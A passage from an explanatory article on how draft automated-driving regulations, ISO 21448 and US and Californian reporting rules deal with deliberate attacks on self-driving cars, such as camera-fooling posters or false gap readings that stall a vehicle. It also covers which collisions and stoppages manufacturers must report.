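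According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The same source summarises a parallel global technical regulation that calls for virtual, track and real-world testing. A manufacturer could use such tests to measure how often a vehicle under attack collides or fails to reach its destination, but is unlikely to face a fixed pass mark for either.

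The draft addresses failure to proceed in a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that a car may still slow down for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even if other road users have to adapt (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is sensible, but an adversary could still use false gap readings to stall a car at such a turn, because each decision to wait would look reasonable on its own.

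GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* addresses deliberate attacks mainly in its reporting duties. It includes a proposal that manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. A poster that fools a camera might not count, because the control unit would be working normally.

Another proposal would remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the driving requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* explains that the automated car doesn't cause every collision and can't avoid every one. Unsolvable scenarios in simulation raise the same problem. If authorities accept the argument, somebody will have to decide which collisions a good driver could have avoided, and the manufacturer will usually have the best data.

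ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera that works poorly in glare. The mud and raindrops in the Passat experiment are typical examples. The standard doesn't cover cyberattacks, which fall under other rules. Because it is about harm to people, a needless stop counts as a problem if it could injure someone, for instance through a rear-end collision, but not if it only makes passengers late.

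### What companies have to report in the United States

The United States isn't bound to adopt the global technical regulation. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country in the underlying agreement should start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation, but can decline if it gives written reasons.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, but not cases where a car blocks a street without hitting anything. NHTSA (2026) asked for permission to reinstate the reporting for three years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists interactions with emergency responders as a possible chapter, which could cover cars that block ambulances, but the comment period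 runs until July 2027.

California's definition of a stoppage, which Waymo used in its report on the San Francisco blackout, covers cases that the crash reports miss. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so a car that a prankster has disabled with a traffic cone should count just like one with a software fault. To estimate a success rate from such reports, the public would also need to know how many trips the cars attempted and which stops and crashes happened on the same trip.
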